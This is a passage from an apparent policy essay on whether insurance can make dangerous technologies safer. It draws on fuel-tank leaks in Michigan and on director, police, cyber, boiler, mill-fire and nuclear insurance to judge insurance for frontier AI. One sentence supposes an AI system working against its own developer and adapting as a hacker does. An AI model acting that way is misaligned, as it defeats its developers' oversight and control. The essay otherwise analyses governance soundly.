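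Flood experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about dangerous technology. Homeowners who skimp on flood protection suffer the damage themselves, and insurance rarely compensates them fully, whereas a laboratory or software company that skimps on safety may harm only strangers.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Other experiments put participants in the position of a firm that endangers other people. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) compares strict liability, negligence and no liability. Each firm could spend money to make an accident less likely, but the authorities could not see how much it spent, and it could not always compensate its victims.

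Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both produced more safety than no liability. How much a firm could afford to pay its victims made no difference to its spending on safety. Angelova and colleagues list this among the results that agreed with theory. It need not contradict the judgment-proof argument, because wealth need not matter if every firm in the game has enough to lose to make precautions worth buying. In the earlier worked example, firms with $70 billion and $200 billion would both have bought the precautions.

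In an experiment that Jacob, Lambert and Garcia report in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, two firms jointly caused a harm and each could pay to reduce it. The firms invested too little in reducing the harm when they didn't have enough money to cover their shares of the damages. Which way of dividing the damages worked better depended on the firms' relative solvency.

Angelova and colleagues found that participants facing no liability spent much more on safety than theory predicted, and that liability increased their spending much less than predicted. Many people evidently dislike hurting strangers, even in a game. In *Laws and Norms*, an experiment by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, participants could earn money from actions that might impose losses on strangers. Some faced a law so weakly enforced that breaking it was still profitable. The researchers concluded that liability rules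 strengthened considerate behaviour, and that strict liability probably did so more than negligence.

Managers have consciences too, but they also answer to shareholders and face competitors who may be less scrupulous, so these games may understate how much financial incentives matter to companies. The games also included no insurers, so they provide evidence about whether a firm would be careless without insurance, but not about whether a premium would make it careful.

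### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence on premiums comes from filling stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from about 236,000 underground fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana between 1990 and 2003. Most leaks begin when a steel tank or pipe corrodes. A leak grows if nobody stops it, and in severe cases it pollutes drinking water.

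In the late 1980s, federal regulations began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, usually by having at least $1 million of cover. Many stations were small businesses, and cleaning up a substantial leak could cost more than a station's lifetime profit. The rule was therefore an insurance mandate for firms that were often judgment-proof.

All three states set up public funds to provide the cover. In a typical fund, an owner paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and a tax on fuel supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

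Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, asked $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent to the premium. In 1997 one of three insurers refused to cover a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, and the other two quoted $3,800 and $5,610.

The table gives the average number of leaks reported each year per 100 facilities, including closed ones. It excludes 1995, when Michigan changed systems.

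| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public, flat rate | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public, flat rate | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal law required better tanks by the end of 1998. Yin and colleagues used the other two states, and Illinois in particular, to estimate what would have happened in Michigan without the switch. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. That is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, avoiding these leaks saved about $400 million.

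This comparison is unusually good for two reasons. Nearly every owner used the public fund while it existed, and every owner lost it at the same time, so the result can't be due to safer owners choosing private insurance. An expected decline in leaks also wasn't Michigan's reason for switching, since consultants had predicted more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

The estimate of 3,200 leaks depends on assuming that, without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. Its rate would then have reached about 3.5, and the switch to private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks over the eight years. This is still a large effect, about a quarter fewer leaks than Michigan would otherwise have had.

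### Why Michigan had fewer leaks

Michigan and Illinois lost filling stations at almost the same rate between 1990 and 2003, with the share still operating in Michigan falling from 90 to 34 percent. But Michigan's leak-prone stations closed sooner, which accounts for about half of its extra improvement over Illinois.

The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their yearly leaks fell from 8.1 to 3.5 per 100 in Michigan, and from 6.3 to 3.7 in Illinois. The Michigan stations reduced their number of tanks by 16 percent, while those in Illinois kept almost all of theirs. The average number of tanks over 20 years old per station was 31 percent higher in the later period in Illinois, but did not grow in Michigan.

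The premiums were large enough to explain this. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing tanks a year early cost an owner roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. A privately insured owner therefore saved money by replacing the tanks at once, while an owner in the public fund would have spent the $2,700 without saving anything on cover.

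Insurers needed little information to bring this about, because a tank's age and material are easy to check and are good predictors of whether it will leak. The study cannot establish whether owners became more careful from day to day, because nobody had systematic records of how well they maintained their equipment. It is good evidence that insurers can reward a visible, lasting improvement, but much weaker evidence that they can reward good habits.

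Some of the credit also belongs to the government, because insurers were in effect enforcing a public safety standard early. Federal law let owners keep substandard tanks until the end of 1998, but private insurers often refused to cover them before then. The public funds nominally required owners to meet federal standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that funds did not always use their power to withhold payment. When the federal deadline passed, the number of operating stations fell abruptly in Illinois but not in Michigan, where most owners of old tanks had apparently already upgraded or closed. Where no public standard exists, as for much of frontier AI, insurers would first have to work out what to demand.

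### Doubts about the fuel-tank result

Michigan changed other rules at about the same time. According to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013), laws passed in 1995 and 1996 tied liability to whoever had caused the contamination and matched the required cleanup to the danger at each site. Narrower liability probably didn't make owners more careful, but it might have changed how hard they looked for leaks. Because only Michigan switched to private insurance, the study can't fully separate the effect of insurance from the effects of other changes unique to the state. Its published margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for the possible effects of these other changes.

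The figures also count only reported leaks, and privately insured owners had a reason not to report them. An owner who reported a leak had to pay a deductible of $5,000 or more and then a higher premium. Yin and colleagues reply that hiding a leak was risky because the fine was $11,000 a day, inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers would normally test a station too. Federal officials had no evidence that privately insured owners reported less.

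A stronger worry is that a rush of claims may have inflated Michigan's early figures, from before the switch. In 1992 Michigan's fund announced that it would stop accepting claims after 90 days, though new legislation kept it open. The announcement gave owners good reason to search for old leaks while the fund would still pay for the cleanup. But Michigan's leak rate was above the Illinois rate every year through 1995, so a single rush of claims cannot explain the whole result.

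There is also a bias in the other direction. Owners often discover leaks when they upgrade their tanks, as North Carolina's environmental regulator (DEQ) has observed. Michigan's owners replaced old tanks sooner, so they probably also found old leaks sooner, which would hide part of the improvement. On balance the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than the published figures suggest.

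### What uninsured owners would have done

The study compares private insurance with a public fund, so it does not show whether private insurance was better than no insurance. The public fund had removed most of an owner's reason to prevent leaks, and private premiums restored some of it.

A rough calculation suggests that premiums may not have fully restored the incentive to replace old tanks that insurance had removed. In the early 1990s, nearly 9 percent of Michigan's operating facilities reported a leak each year, and a typical cleanup cost between $60,000 and $100,000. At $80,000 a leak, the expected cost per facility was about $7,000 a year. An uninsured owner who could afford the cleanup would have saved that much by replacing the tanks, assuming the new ones never leaked. An insured owner saved only about $3,300 in premiums, and perhaps $400 more by avoiding the deductible.

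On these figures, an uninsured owner with more than about $40,000 to lose had a stronger reason to replace old tanks than an insured one. Acquiring and developing a site cost $100,000 or more, so many owners may have had over $40,000 at stake. Private insurance could have made the poorest owners more careful and the rest less so. The best argument for it is that a small business may ignore a one-in-eleven chance of a leak but has to pay a $3,300 bill.

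### Michigan's return to a public fund

Michigan later stopped relying on private insurance. Its advisory board concluded in 2013 that private cover was "not the best method" of protecting health and the environment, and recommended a new public programme. Six of the nine people on the board came from oil companies or fuel trade associations, whose members stood to gain from cheaper cover.

The board was worried about unpaid cleanups and did not consider whether private insurance had prevented leaks. Its report reprints a 2011 federal study that describes a Michigan survey of tank owners. Of the 20 who had claimed on private policies, ten received full payment, seven received nothing, and three had part of their claim refused. Only 62 of the 556 owners surveyed replied, so these proportions may be far off. The federal researchers also read 25 insurance policies and found that 22 excluded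 losses caused by breaking environmental laws. They could not decide whether private insurance was working.

Such an exclusion helps prevention but harms compensation. An owner who knows that insurance won't cover an illegal tank has a reason to replace it, but if the tank leaks first and the owner can't pay for the cleanup, the fuel may stay in the ground. The same conflict would arise if an AI developer's insurance excluded accidents caused by breaches of a safety code.

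The Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015) summarises the law that created the new fund, which was again financed by a fee on fuel. At first owners had to pay the first $50,000 of each claim, but those with fewer than eight tanks could reduce this to $15,000 by paying $500 a year per tank. In December 2016 the state cut the deductible to $10,000 for larger owners and $2,000 for smaller ones, as GGTM Law's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Amended* (2017) explains. The fund now charges no premium, according to the *FAQ* from EGLE, Michigan's environment department.

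The original deductible left the owner with 40 percent of the bill for a $125,000 cleanup, while the current deductible for small owners leaves them with less than 2 percent. Michigan has therefore restored the weak incentive that Yin and colleagues blamed for its earlier leaks. The damage should be smaller this time, because the state had fewer than 19,000 tanks in 2013, down from more than 72,000 in 1991, and officials rated 62 percent of them low risk.

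A study of leaks since the new fund opened could test the original result by checking whether leaks increased once the fund replaced risk-based premiums. Yin and colleagues also suggested repeating their work in the nine other states that had closed their public funds by 2007. Until then, the strongest statistical evidence for risk-based premiums comes mainly from one state. The episode should also concern supporters of insurance mandates, because companies that pay risk-based premiums may persuade a government to abolish them even where they have worked.

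### Deaths on the road and at work

Research on car insurance comes closer to a comparison with no insurance, because many American drivers had none until their states made it compulsory. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia concluded that wider insurance increased road deaths, as moral hazard predicts. Insured drivers still have reasons to be careful, because they risk their own lives as well as other people's and car insurers usually charge more after an accident. If insurance can make drivers less careful despite this, charging by risk does not guarantee a net benefit.

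Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found that workers' compensation reduced workplace deaths. Under this American system, employers pay for injuries at work, usually through insurance.

The two results may differ because workers' compensation changed liability as well as insurance. Negligent drivers were usually liable for crashes already, so buying insurance mainly moved the cost to someone else. Workers' compensation made employers pay for injuries even when nobody could prove they were at fault, and this new cost may have saved the lives. This fits the view of Weil and others that an insurance mandate needs to be backed by a liability rule.

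### From frequent losses to rare disasters

Michigan's filling stations had about 1,700 reported leaks a year before the state changed systems, which is enough to detect a fairly modest effect. Suppose insurance reduces accidents by 20 percent in one of two equal-sized groups. Researchers would need about 350 accidents in the other group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Michigan's filling stations had that many leaks in less than three months. The hundred laboratories imagined earlier would take about 3,500 years, because they would have only one serious accident every ten years between them.

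The researchers could count smaller accidents instead, which works best when a disaster develops from a common mishap. The worst water pollution from fuel, for example, begins with small leaks that nobody stops. Some laboratory disasters may develop in the same way. In the earlier example of pathogen research, infections were 200 times as common as pandemics, and a precaution that halved infections would also halve pandemics if it worked equally well against the most contagious germs.

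Even for fuel tanks, nobody has measured whether insurance reduced severe pollution. Yin and colleagues counted every leak equally, whether the station caught it early or it ruined a town's wells. Their results make it likely that severe pollution fell along with the number of leaks. But a fall in small accidents is much weaker evidence of a fall in disasters when the disasters have a separate cause, such as somebody deliberately using an AI system to make a weapon.

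Tank owners also had $1 million of cover for a cleanup that cost $125,000 on average, so the insurer would usually bear almost the whole loss and had reason to set premiums that reflected the risk. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, could cost several times the available cover, so an insurer would have much less reason to reward precautions against it.

An insurer against technological catastrophe would also have no predictor as useful as the age of a tank. Tank insurers only had to set prices, because engineers already knew that old steel corrodes, thousands of past leaks had confirmed it, and owners could buy a better tank for about $3,000 more than a basic one.

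## Interviews with insurers and the record of cyber insurance

An insurer could learn most of what it needed to know about a fuel tank from its age and material. Insurers of company directors, police departments and computer networks have to judge how well people do their jobs, which is closer to what an insurer of AI developers would have to do. Researchers have asked insurers in all three markets how they do this. They found that police insurers intervened a good deal in how their clients worked, while directors' insurers hardly intervened at all. Cyber insurers demanded little of their clients until crime had caused the insurers large losses.

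### Insurance for company directors

Shareholders who think that managers have misled them can sue, and nearly every American public company buys directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to pay for such lawsuits. For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed 41 people in this business between late 2004 and early 2006. Just over half were underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, and they came from 14 insurers. The rest were brokers, actuaries, claims specialists, lawyers, and managers who bought D&O insurance for their companies.

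The underwriters said they tried to charge badly run companies more. They cared less about a company's formal structures than about its culture and the character of its managers. But a second article from this research, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007), found that after selling a policy, D&O insurers neither monitored how the company was run nor controlled legal costs once a lawsuit began.

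The prices probably did little on their own to change behaviour. A public company had about a 2 percent chance of a shareholder class action each year, and the average settlement in 2005 was about $24 million. Even if every lawsuit had ended in a payment that large, the expected cost was only about $480,000 a year, plus legal fees. A company that halved its risk might have saved a few hundred thousand dollars, which would have gone to its shareholders, not to the managers whose conduct created the risk. Baker and Griffith partly blame this conflict of interest for the lack of monitoring, because managers buy the cover for their own reasons.

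*Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on Baker and Griffith's later book, summarises their findings more bleakly, reporting that D&O premiums do not vary with risk. Underwriters may try to price by risk and still fail, because character is hard to measure and a competitor can always offer a lower price.

Verstein (2022) argues in *Changing Guards* that insurers can also recover their losses later. If an insurer pays a $20 million claim and then charges the company an extra $2 million a year for ten years, it has in effect made a loan, so it had little reason to prevent the claim. Verstein proposes making companies change insurers regularly. An insurer would also have more reason to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin the policyholder, because nobody would be left to repay it. Similarly, Miazad's (2024) interviews suggest that D&O insurers are beginning to monitor how companies handle climate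 change, a risk to the insurers' own finances.

### Insurance for the police

American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct, and the policies often cover even deliberate assaults. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, the law professor John Rappaport studied this market by interviewing more than thirty people, including insurers, civil rights lawyers, city attorneys, police chiefs and consultants.

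*How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), Rappaport's CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of his own work, describes insurers that help write police departments' rules on matters such as strip searches. They subsidise simulators in which officers practise deciding when to use force, inspect internal records, and ride along in patrol cars. One insurer sent representatives to listen to gossip in bars where police officers drank. Some insurers have pressed departments to dismiss officers, including chiefs, and some towns have closed their police forces after losing cover.

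One likely reason for the contrast with D&O is that the city buys the insurance and can give the police chief orders. University of Chicago Law School's *John Rappaport on “How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police”* describes an insurer who would phone the city manager if a department ignored his advice, hoping that the manager would then call the chief. Premiums can also rise enough for a city to notice. Madison, Wisconsin, paid $13 million over three police shootings between 2015 and 2018, and its premiums rose 42 percent, according to Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?*. An AI developer's executives, like company directors, would choose the insurer that supervised them unless a law limited their choice.

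Rappaport also found two areas where police insurers do badly. The first is small towns, whose premiums are too low to cover individual supervision. The second is wrongful convictions, which are rare and extremely expensive, and lead to lawsuits long after the misconduct. Insurers sometimes ignored this risk and sometimes overreacted to the latest large claim. As far as Rappaport knew, none of them charged more to departments that failed to record interrogations on video, although recording helps prevent false confessions and insurers could easily check whether departments did it. This is a bad sign for rare disasters, because the insurers did not ask for a known precaution.

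Nobody has shown that police insurance reduces misconduct overall. Rappaport says there is too little data to prove that claims have fallen, and that the big question is whether insurers' efforts offset moral hazard. Comparing insured towns with the largest cities, which mostly insure themselves, would not settle the question, because a city like New York differs from a small town in too many other ways.

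Interview evidence may be biased, because insurers have an obvious reason to exaggerate how useful they are, and the ones who agree to talk may be the most conscientious. Baker and Griffith acknowledged that their sample was not random and their sources were not unbiased, and they interviewed people on every side of the transaction to compensate. The small size of their sample matters less because two insurers collected more than half of the premiums for primary D&O cover. Their main finding is also unflattering to the people they interviewed, which makes it more believable than an insurer's description of its own training programme.

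### Early hopes for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest thing to a completed trial of using insurance to regulate the safety of a fast-moving technology. It grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to disclose thefts of personal data. Customers began to sue, and insurers offered to cover the legal costs. Insurers later covered other losses, such as ransoms and business lost while a network was down.

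In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recalls that officials hoped insurers would use their claims data to find out which precautions worked, and give discounts to companies that took them. Officials also hoped insurers would revise their requirements every year, much faster than a government could revise a regulation. Ben-Shahar and Logue published their general case for outsourcing regulation to insurers also in 2012.

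Total American cyber insurance premiums rose by half between 2016 and 2019, to $3.1 billion, according to Talesh in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) notes that at least four million American firms had cover by 2020. Insurers mostly assessed these firms with long questionnaires. A typical question was whether the firm used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A firm could answer yes and forget that some of its old accounts still needed only a password. Most insurers then based the premium on the firm's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

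Dividing the premiums by the number of policyholders gives an average of less than $800 a firm, though this includes some very large customers and the two figures come from slightly different years. An insurer can spend only part of that on checking a firm's security, which is too little to send an engineer to inspect the network, and this largely explains why insurers use questionnaires.

Talesh interviewed 70 people in and around the industry and attended eight of its conferences between 2016 and 2022. He calls cyber insurers "symbolic regulators" because their advice and software reassured customers and the public without improving security much. He mainly blames competition for market share, which made insurers reluctant to charge careless firms more or turn them away. Insurers also relied on outside security scans that were often inaccurate. Talesh cites a study of policies that found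 insurers rarely used discounts to change behaviour, and another that found premiums fell between 2009 and 2019. Later events suggest that insurers were charging too little during that period, rather than that firms were becoming safer.

### Ransomware and stricter conditions

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Schwarcz and Wolff report that a sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also became stricter about security, and now broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack).

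Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, says multi-factor authentication became standard because insurers were anxious about cyber risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees insurers' new requirements as proof that they can find precautions that keep working even when attackers adapt. He adds that insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

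This is the best evidence that cyber insurance has made anyone safer, and it resembles what happened in Michigan. Security experts already recommended multi-factor authentication, but in January 2021 the US government's cybersecurity agency was still finding victims of attacks on cloud services who had not adopted it. Insurers could add a penalty for going without it. Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers still have little evidence about which security measures work best, and can't easily tell whether a customer has set them up properly.

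Cyber insurers tightened their conditions after two years of heavy losses, which is troubling for anyone who hopes insurance can prevent catastrophes. They could learn from ransomware claims because each was small compared with the whole market, but the first claim for an AI catastrophe might bankrupt them.

### Why investigators stopped writing reports

Insurers often failed to learn what had gone wrong in an attack, and *Lessons Lost* explains why. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people for the paper, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance business. A policyholder that discovers an attack is supposed to call its insurer's hotline. A law firm usually answers and recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. In many cases the lawyer, not the victim, then hires the investigators.

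The lawyer's involvement may keep the findings out of court. If an investigator writes that criminals got in because the firm had ignored a software update for six months, customers who sue the firm could use that report to prove negligence. Lawyers therefore often told investigators not to produce a formal report or write down what the firm should fix. Some suggested edits that obscured the cause of the attack. Lawyers typically advised against showing written findings to regulators, or even to the insurer paying for the investigation, which therefore could not learn from it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role partly to this supposed power to keep information confidential.

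Cyber insurers reduced liability at the expense of safety. Trout had named this as the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail. He accepts that it has happened and says that only changes in the law can fix it, such as disclosure rules that leave firms less to hide.

Insurers seem to help victims recover. They negotiate investigators' fees in advance, typically at a discount of about 30 percent. People in the industry also told Woods and colleagues that it was a great advantage to have lawyers and technicians who already knew how to work together. A quicker recovery reduces the harm from an attack but does not make the next one less likely.

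The type of insurance may matter as much as the type of danger. Talesh describes a study by Tom Baker and Anja Shortland, who interviewed 25 insurers familiar with kidnapping, ransomware and cyber insurance. They concluded that European kidnap insurers focus on containing the crime, while American liability insurers focus on reducing liability. Showing that the customer was blameless doesn't save a kidnap insurer money, because the kidnappers still demand the ransom.

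### Whether attacks or losses fell

Neither side of the argument about cyber insurance has a comparison as good as the one between fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. Talesh cites more than 4,100 publicly disclosed data breaches in 2021, which exposed over 22 billion records, but such totals are weak evidence about the effect of insurance. Businesses had put far more of their work online since the market began, so breaches could have risen even if insurance prevented some of them. Woods and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that cyber insurance had little effect on prevention.

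Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept their loss ratios under control. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums one year and pays $60 million in claims, then collects $200 million the next year and pays $120 million. Its loss ratio is 60 percent in both years, although its customers' losses have doubled. Stable loss ratios are therefore evidence that insurers have learned to charge enough, but not that their customers are safer.

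Insurance might have encouraged some attacks. Many policies cover ransom payments, so an insured firm may be able to pay more, which gives criminals a reason to look for insured firms. This could make attacks more common even if no policyholder becomes careless. It is unclear from the interviews whether this effect is large, or whether stricter security requirements have outweighed it.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

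In June 2017, malicious software named NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Trout puts the damage at roughly $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Some victims claimed on ordinary property insurance, which insurers had priced without accounting for such an attack.

The largest dispute involved the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action, and the remaining insurers settled before the state's highest court could decide. In 2022, the food company Mondelez and its insurer Zurich settled a similar dispute over about $100 million.

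Insurers responded by rewriting their contracts. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and strictly limit how much cover they sell. The industry has asked the US government for a backstop, but it is unclear which attacks the government would consider catastrophic or what it would want from insurers in return.

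These exclusions depend on who the attacker was, not on how careful the victim had been. If two firms neglect the same software update, an insurer may pay the one attacked by criminals but not the one attacked by a foreign army. The second firm still has reason to be careful, since it bears the whole loss. But its insurer has no reason to reward defences that matter only against governments, even though attacks by governments are the most likely to do damage on a national scale.

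Large losses can occur without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide. Trout puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. A war exclusion does not protect insurers against a mistake by a supplier that thousands of policyholders share. Insurers were also badly placed to prevent the mistake, because they could inspect their own customers but had no leverage over CrowdStrike.

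### Whether AI will repeat the cyber experience

Abraham and Schwarcz reviewed the evidence on many kinds of insurance in 2022 and concluded that insurers almost always do no more than offset moral hazard, and that they face daunting obstacles to doing better. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance and the first two decades of cyber insurance fit this conclusion well. Police insurance fits it less well, because simulators and dismissals go far beyond sharing a loss with the policyholder, but nobody has measured the net effect of these measures.

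In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, and they put the US cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion. This is compatible with Abraham's pessimism about insurance making customers safer, since a market can grow without doing so.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same faults as cyber insurance. They think insurers will again lack data and technical expertise, will avoid inspections that might annoy customers, and will set premiums by a company's size and industry. They would rather have the government require AI companies to report incidents and carry out audits and tests, though they admit regulators would face many of the same difficulties.

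Trout replies that cyber insurers eventually improved, and that AI insurers can start with the methods cyber insurers took years to adopt. The think tank CSIS is less positive in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which says that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature and that insurers still never developed the means to verify what customers told them.

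Trout is right in principle that even crude premiums would discourage rapid deployment, but the premiums would have to be large. A developer with $20 billion in revenue is unlikely to slow down for a premium of $200 million, which is 1 percent of its revenue.

Cyber insurance is a better comparison for some AI accidents than for others. Cyber criminals change their methods when defences improve, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Many AI accidents have no attacker and should be easier to predict. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this in theory, but expect AI to change so quickly that old data will soon be useless outside a few narrow applications. Somebody who wants to build a weapon with an AI system can adapt as a hacker does, and so could an AI system working against its own developer. Trout himself makes an exception for the second case.

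AI insurers will probably begin with poor data too. Companies concealed cyber incidents for years, and Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report them. AI companies have the same reasons to conceal theirs. Trout answers that an insurer need not wait for accidents, because it can cheaply test a working AI system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Cyber insurers could also have tested their customers' networks, but they mostly sent questionnaires because customers and brokers disliked anything more intrusive. AI insurers competing for customers will face the same pressure.

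The best reason to expect a different result with frontier AI is that only a few companies develop it, whereas cyber insurers had millions of customers who each paid little. If each developer paid the $120–200 million a year that Trout's proposed mandate might cost, an insurer could afford to keep a team of engineers at every one. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is therefore much stronger for the many businesses that use AI than for the few that develop it. But D&O insurers also had large corporate customers and did not monitor them, which suggests that an insurer needs both the money to pay for supervision and the ability to insist on it without losing the customer.

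The law could remove some of the incentive to hide mistakes. Under the strict liability that Trout recommends, a report of carelessness would hurt a developer less in court, though the developer might still want to hide evidence that its model caused the accident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to disclose their risks and safeguards, which should help insurers. But it limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A developer hardly needs insurance against a $1 million penalty, so any pressure from insurers would have to come through coverage for ordinary lawsuits.

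The possible losses from AI look worse than those from cyber. NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage, which led to years of litigation and a retreat by insurers from covering state-backed attacks. The catastrophe scenario from Trout's company involves ten times as much direct damage. AI users also depend on a handful of models, much as computer users depend on a few operating systems and cloud providers. Trout agrees with his opponents that insurers left to themselves would exclude such losses. He cites nuclear power, rather than cyber insurance, as evidence that a mutual of AI developers could do better.

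## Boilers, factory fires and nuclear power

Cyber insurers mostly sent their customers questionnaires, but other insurers have sent engineers to inspect dangerous machinery since the nineteenth century. Steam boilers and textile mills have the longest records of such inspection, and nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. Accidents became much rarer in all three industries, but insurers weren't solely responsible, because governments and engineers were working on the same problems.

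### Steam boilers

The boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. A year later, a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. They followed the example of an association in Manchester, England, which employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers. The Hartford company inspected boilers, told owners what to repair, and promised to pay for the damage if a boiler exploded anyway. For much of its history, the company spent more on inspections than on claims.

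Boiler explosions nevertheless became more common for decades. The United States had about 200 a year in the 1880s and nearly 400 a year around 1900, when they killed more than 200 people annually. These totals are a poor measure of what the inspectors achieved, because factories were installing boilers quickly and many owners had no insurance.

A lower explosion rate among the company's own customers wouldn't show that insurance made boilers safer either, because the company could refuse to insure bad ones. Suppose a sound boiler has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exploding each year and a worn-out one has a 1-in-1,000 chance. An insurer that accepted only sound boilers would have a low explosion rate even if it had never persuaded anyone to repair a worn-out one. Some owners surely made repairs to qualify for cover, but nobody knows how many explosions this prevented.

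Inspectors also couldn't see every fault. In 1905 a boiler with a crack hidden in a riveted seam exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced a detailed boiler code in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code in 1915 that other states adopted. Explosions later became rare, but by then manufacturers were also using better steel and stronger joints, and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors.

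Insurance and regulation largely worked together on boiler safety. Insurers' engineers helped to write the codes, and many states let an insurer's inspector certify a boiler instead of a government inspector. The codes probably did most to eliminate bad designs, while insurers were well placed to find corrosion and faulty valves in boilers already in use.

### Mill fires

Cotton dust, oily floors and open lamps made early textile mills prone to fire. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, had spent heavily on fire protection, but insurers refused to give him a discount for it. In 1835 he and other owners founded a mutual insurer. Members paid a deposit and got back whatever was left after fire losses and expenses. Other mill owners copied the arrangement, and these insurers became known as the factory mutuals.

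The mutuals inspected their members' mills and turned away owners who would not make improvements. They promoted heavy timber floors that burned slowly and, from the 1880s, automatic sprinklers. Members' losses, as a share of the value insured, fell severalfold between the mid-nineteenth century and the First World War.

Sprinklers probably explain much of that fall. This weakens the case for crediting the mutuals only if mill owners would have installed sprinklers just as soon without the mutuals. Some would have, since a fire could also mean months of lost orders. But in 1890 a group of ordinary insurers, evidently convinced that the mutuals' methods worked, formed an association to offer well-protected factories similar terms. This is the kind of competition over safety that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe.

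Mill fires were an easy case for insurance because they mostly destroyed the policyholder's own property, happened often enough for insurers to learn from them, and were small enough for insurers to pay for. A reactor accident also damages the operator's own plant, but most of the harm falls on others, and such accidents are too rare for insurers to learn from and too large for them to pay for.

### An insurance pool for reactors

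When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the companies asked insurers for $50–100 million of liability cover. Butler guessed in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, written around 1959, that the whole world market could previously have offered at most $20 million for any one risk. In 1956 American insurers formed two pools, which had 246 member companies by 1959 and could together cover $60 million.

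Earlier pools had lost money to adverse selection, because insurers used them only for risks they didn't want to keep. Members of the nuclear pools therefore had to place every reactor with the pool. They also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies, so that one accident would not produce claims on many policies.

Nobody knew what to charge for insuring a reactor. A government study in 1957 estimated that a complete meltdown could kill up to 3,400 people and do up to $7 billion of property damage. The experts who were willing to guess the odds put them between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year for each reactor. At those odds, the expected claims from a meltdown on a $60 million policy were between six cents and $600 a year. The larger insurance pool alone collected more than $500,000 in premiums in 1959, so insurers must also have been charging for their uncertainty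 and for smaller accidents.

### The Price-Anderson Act layer by layer

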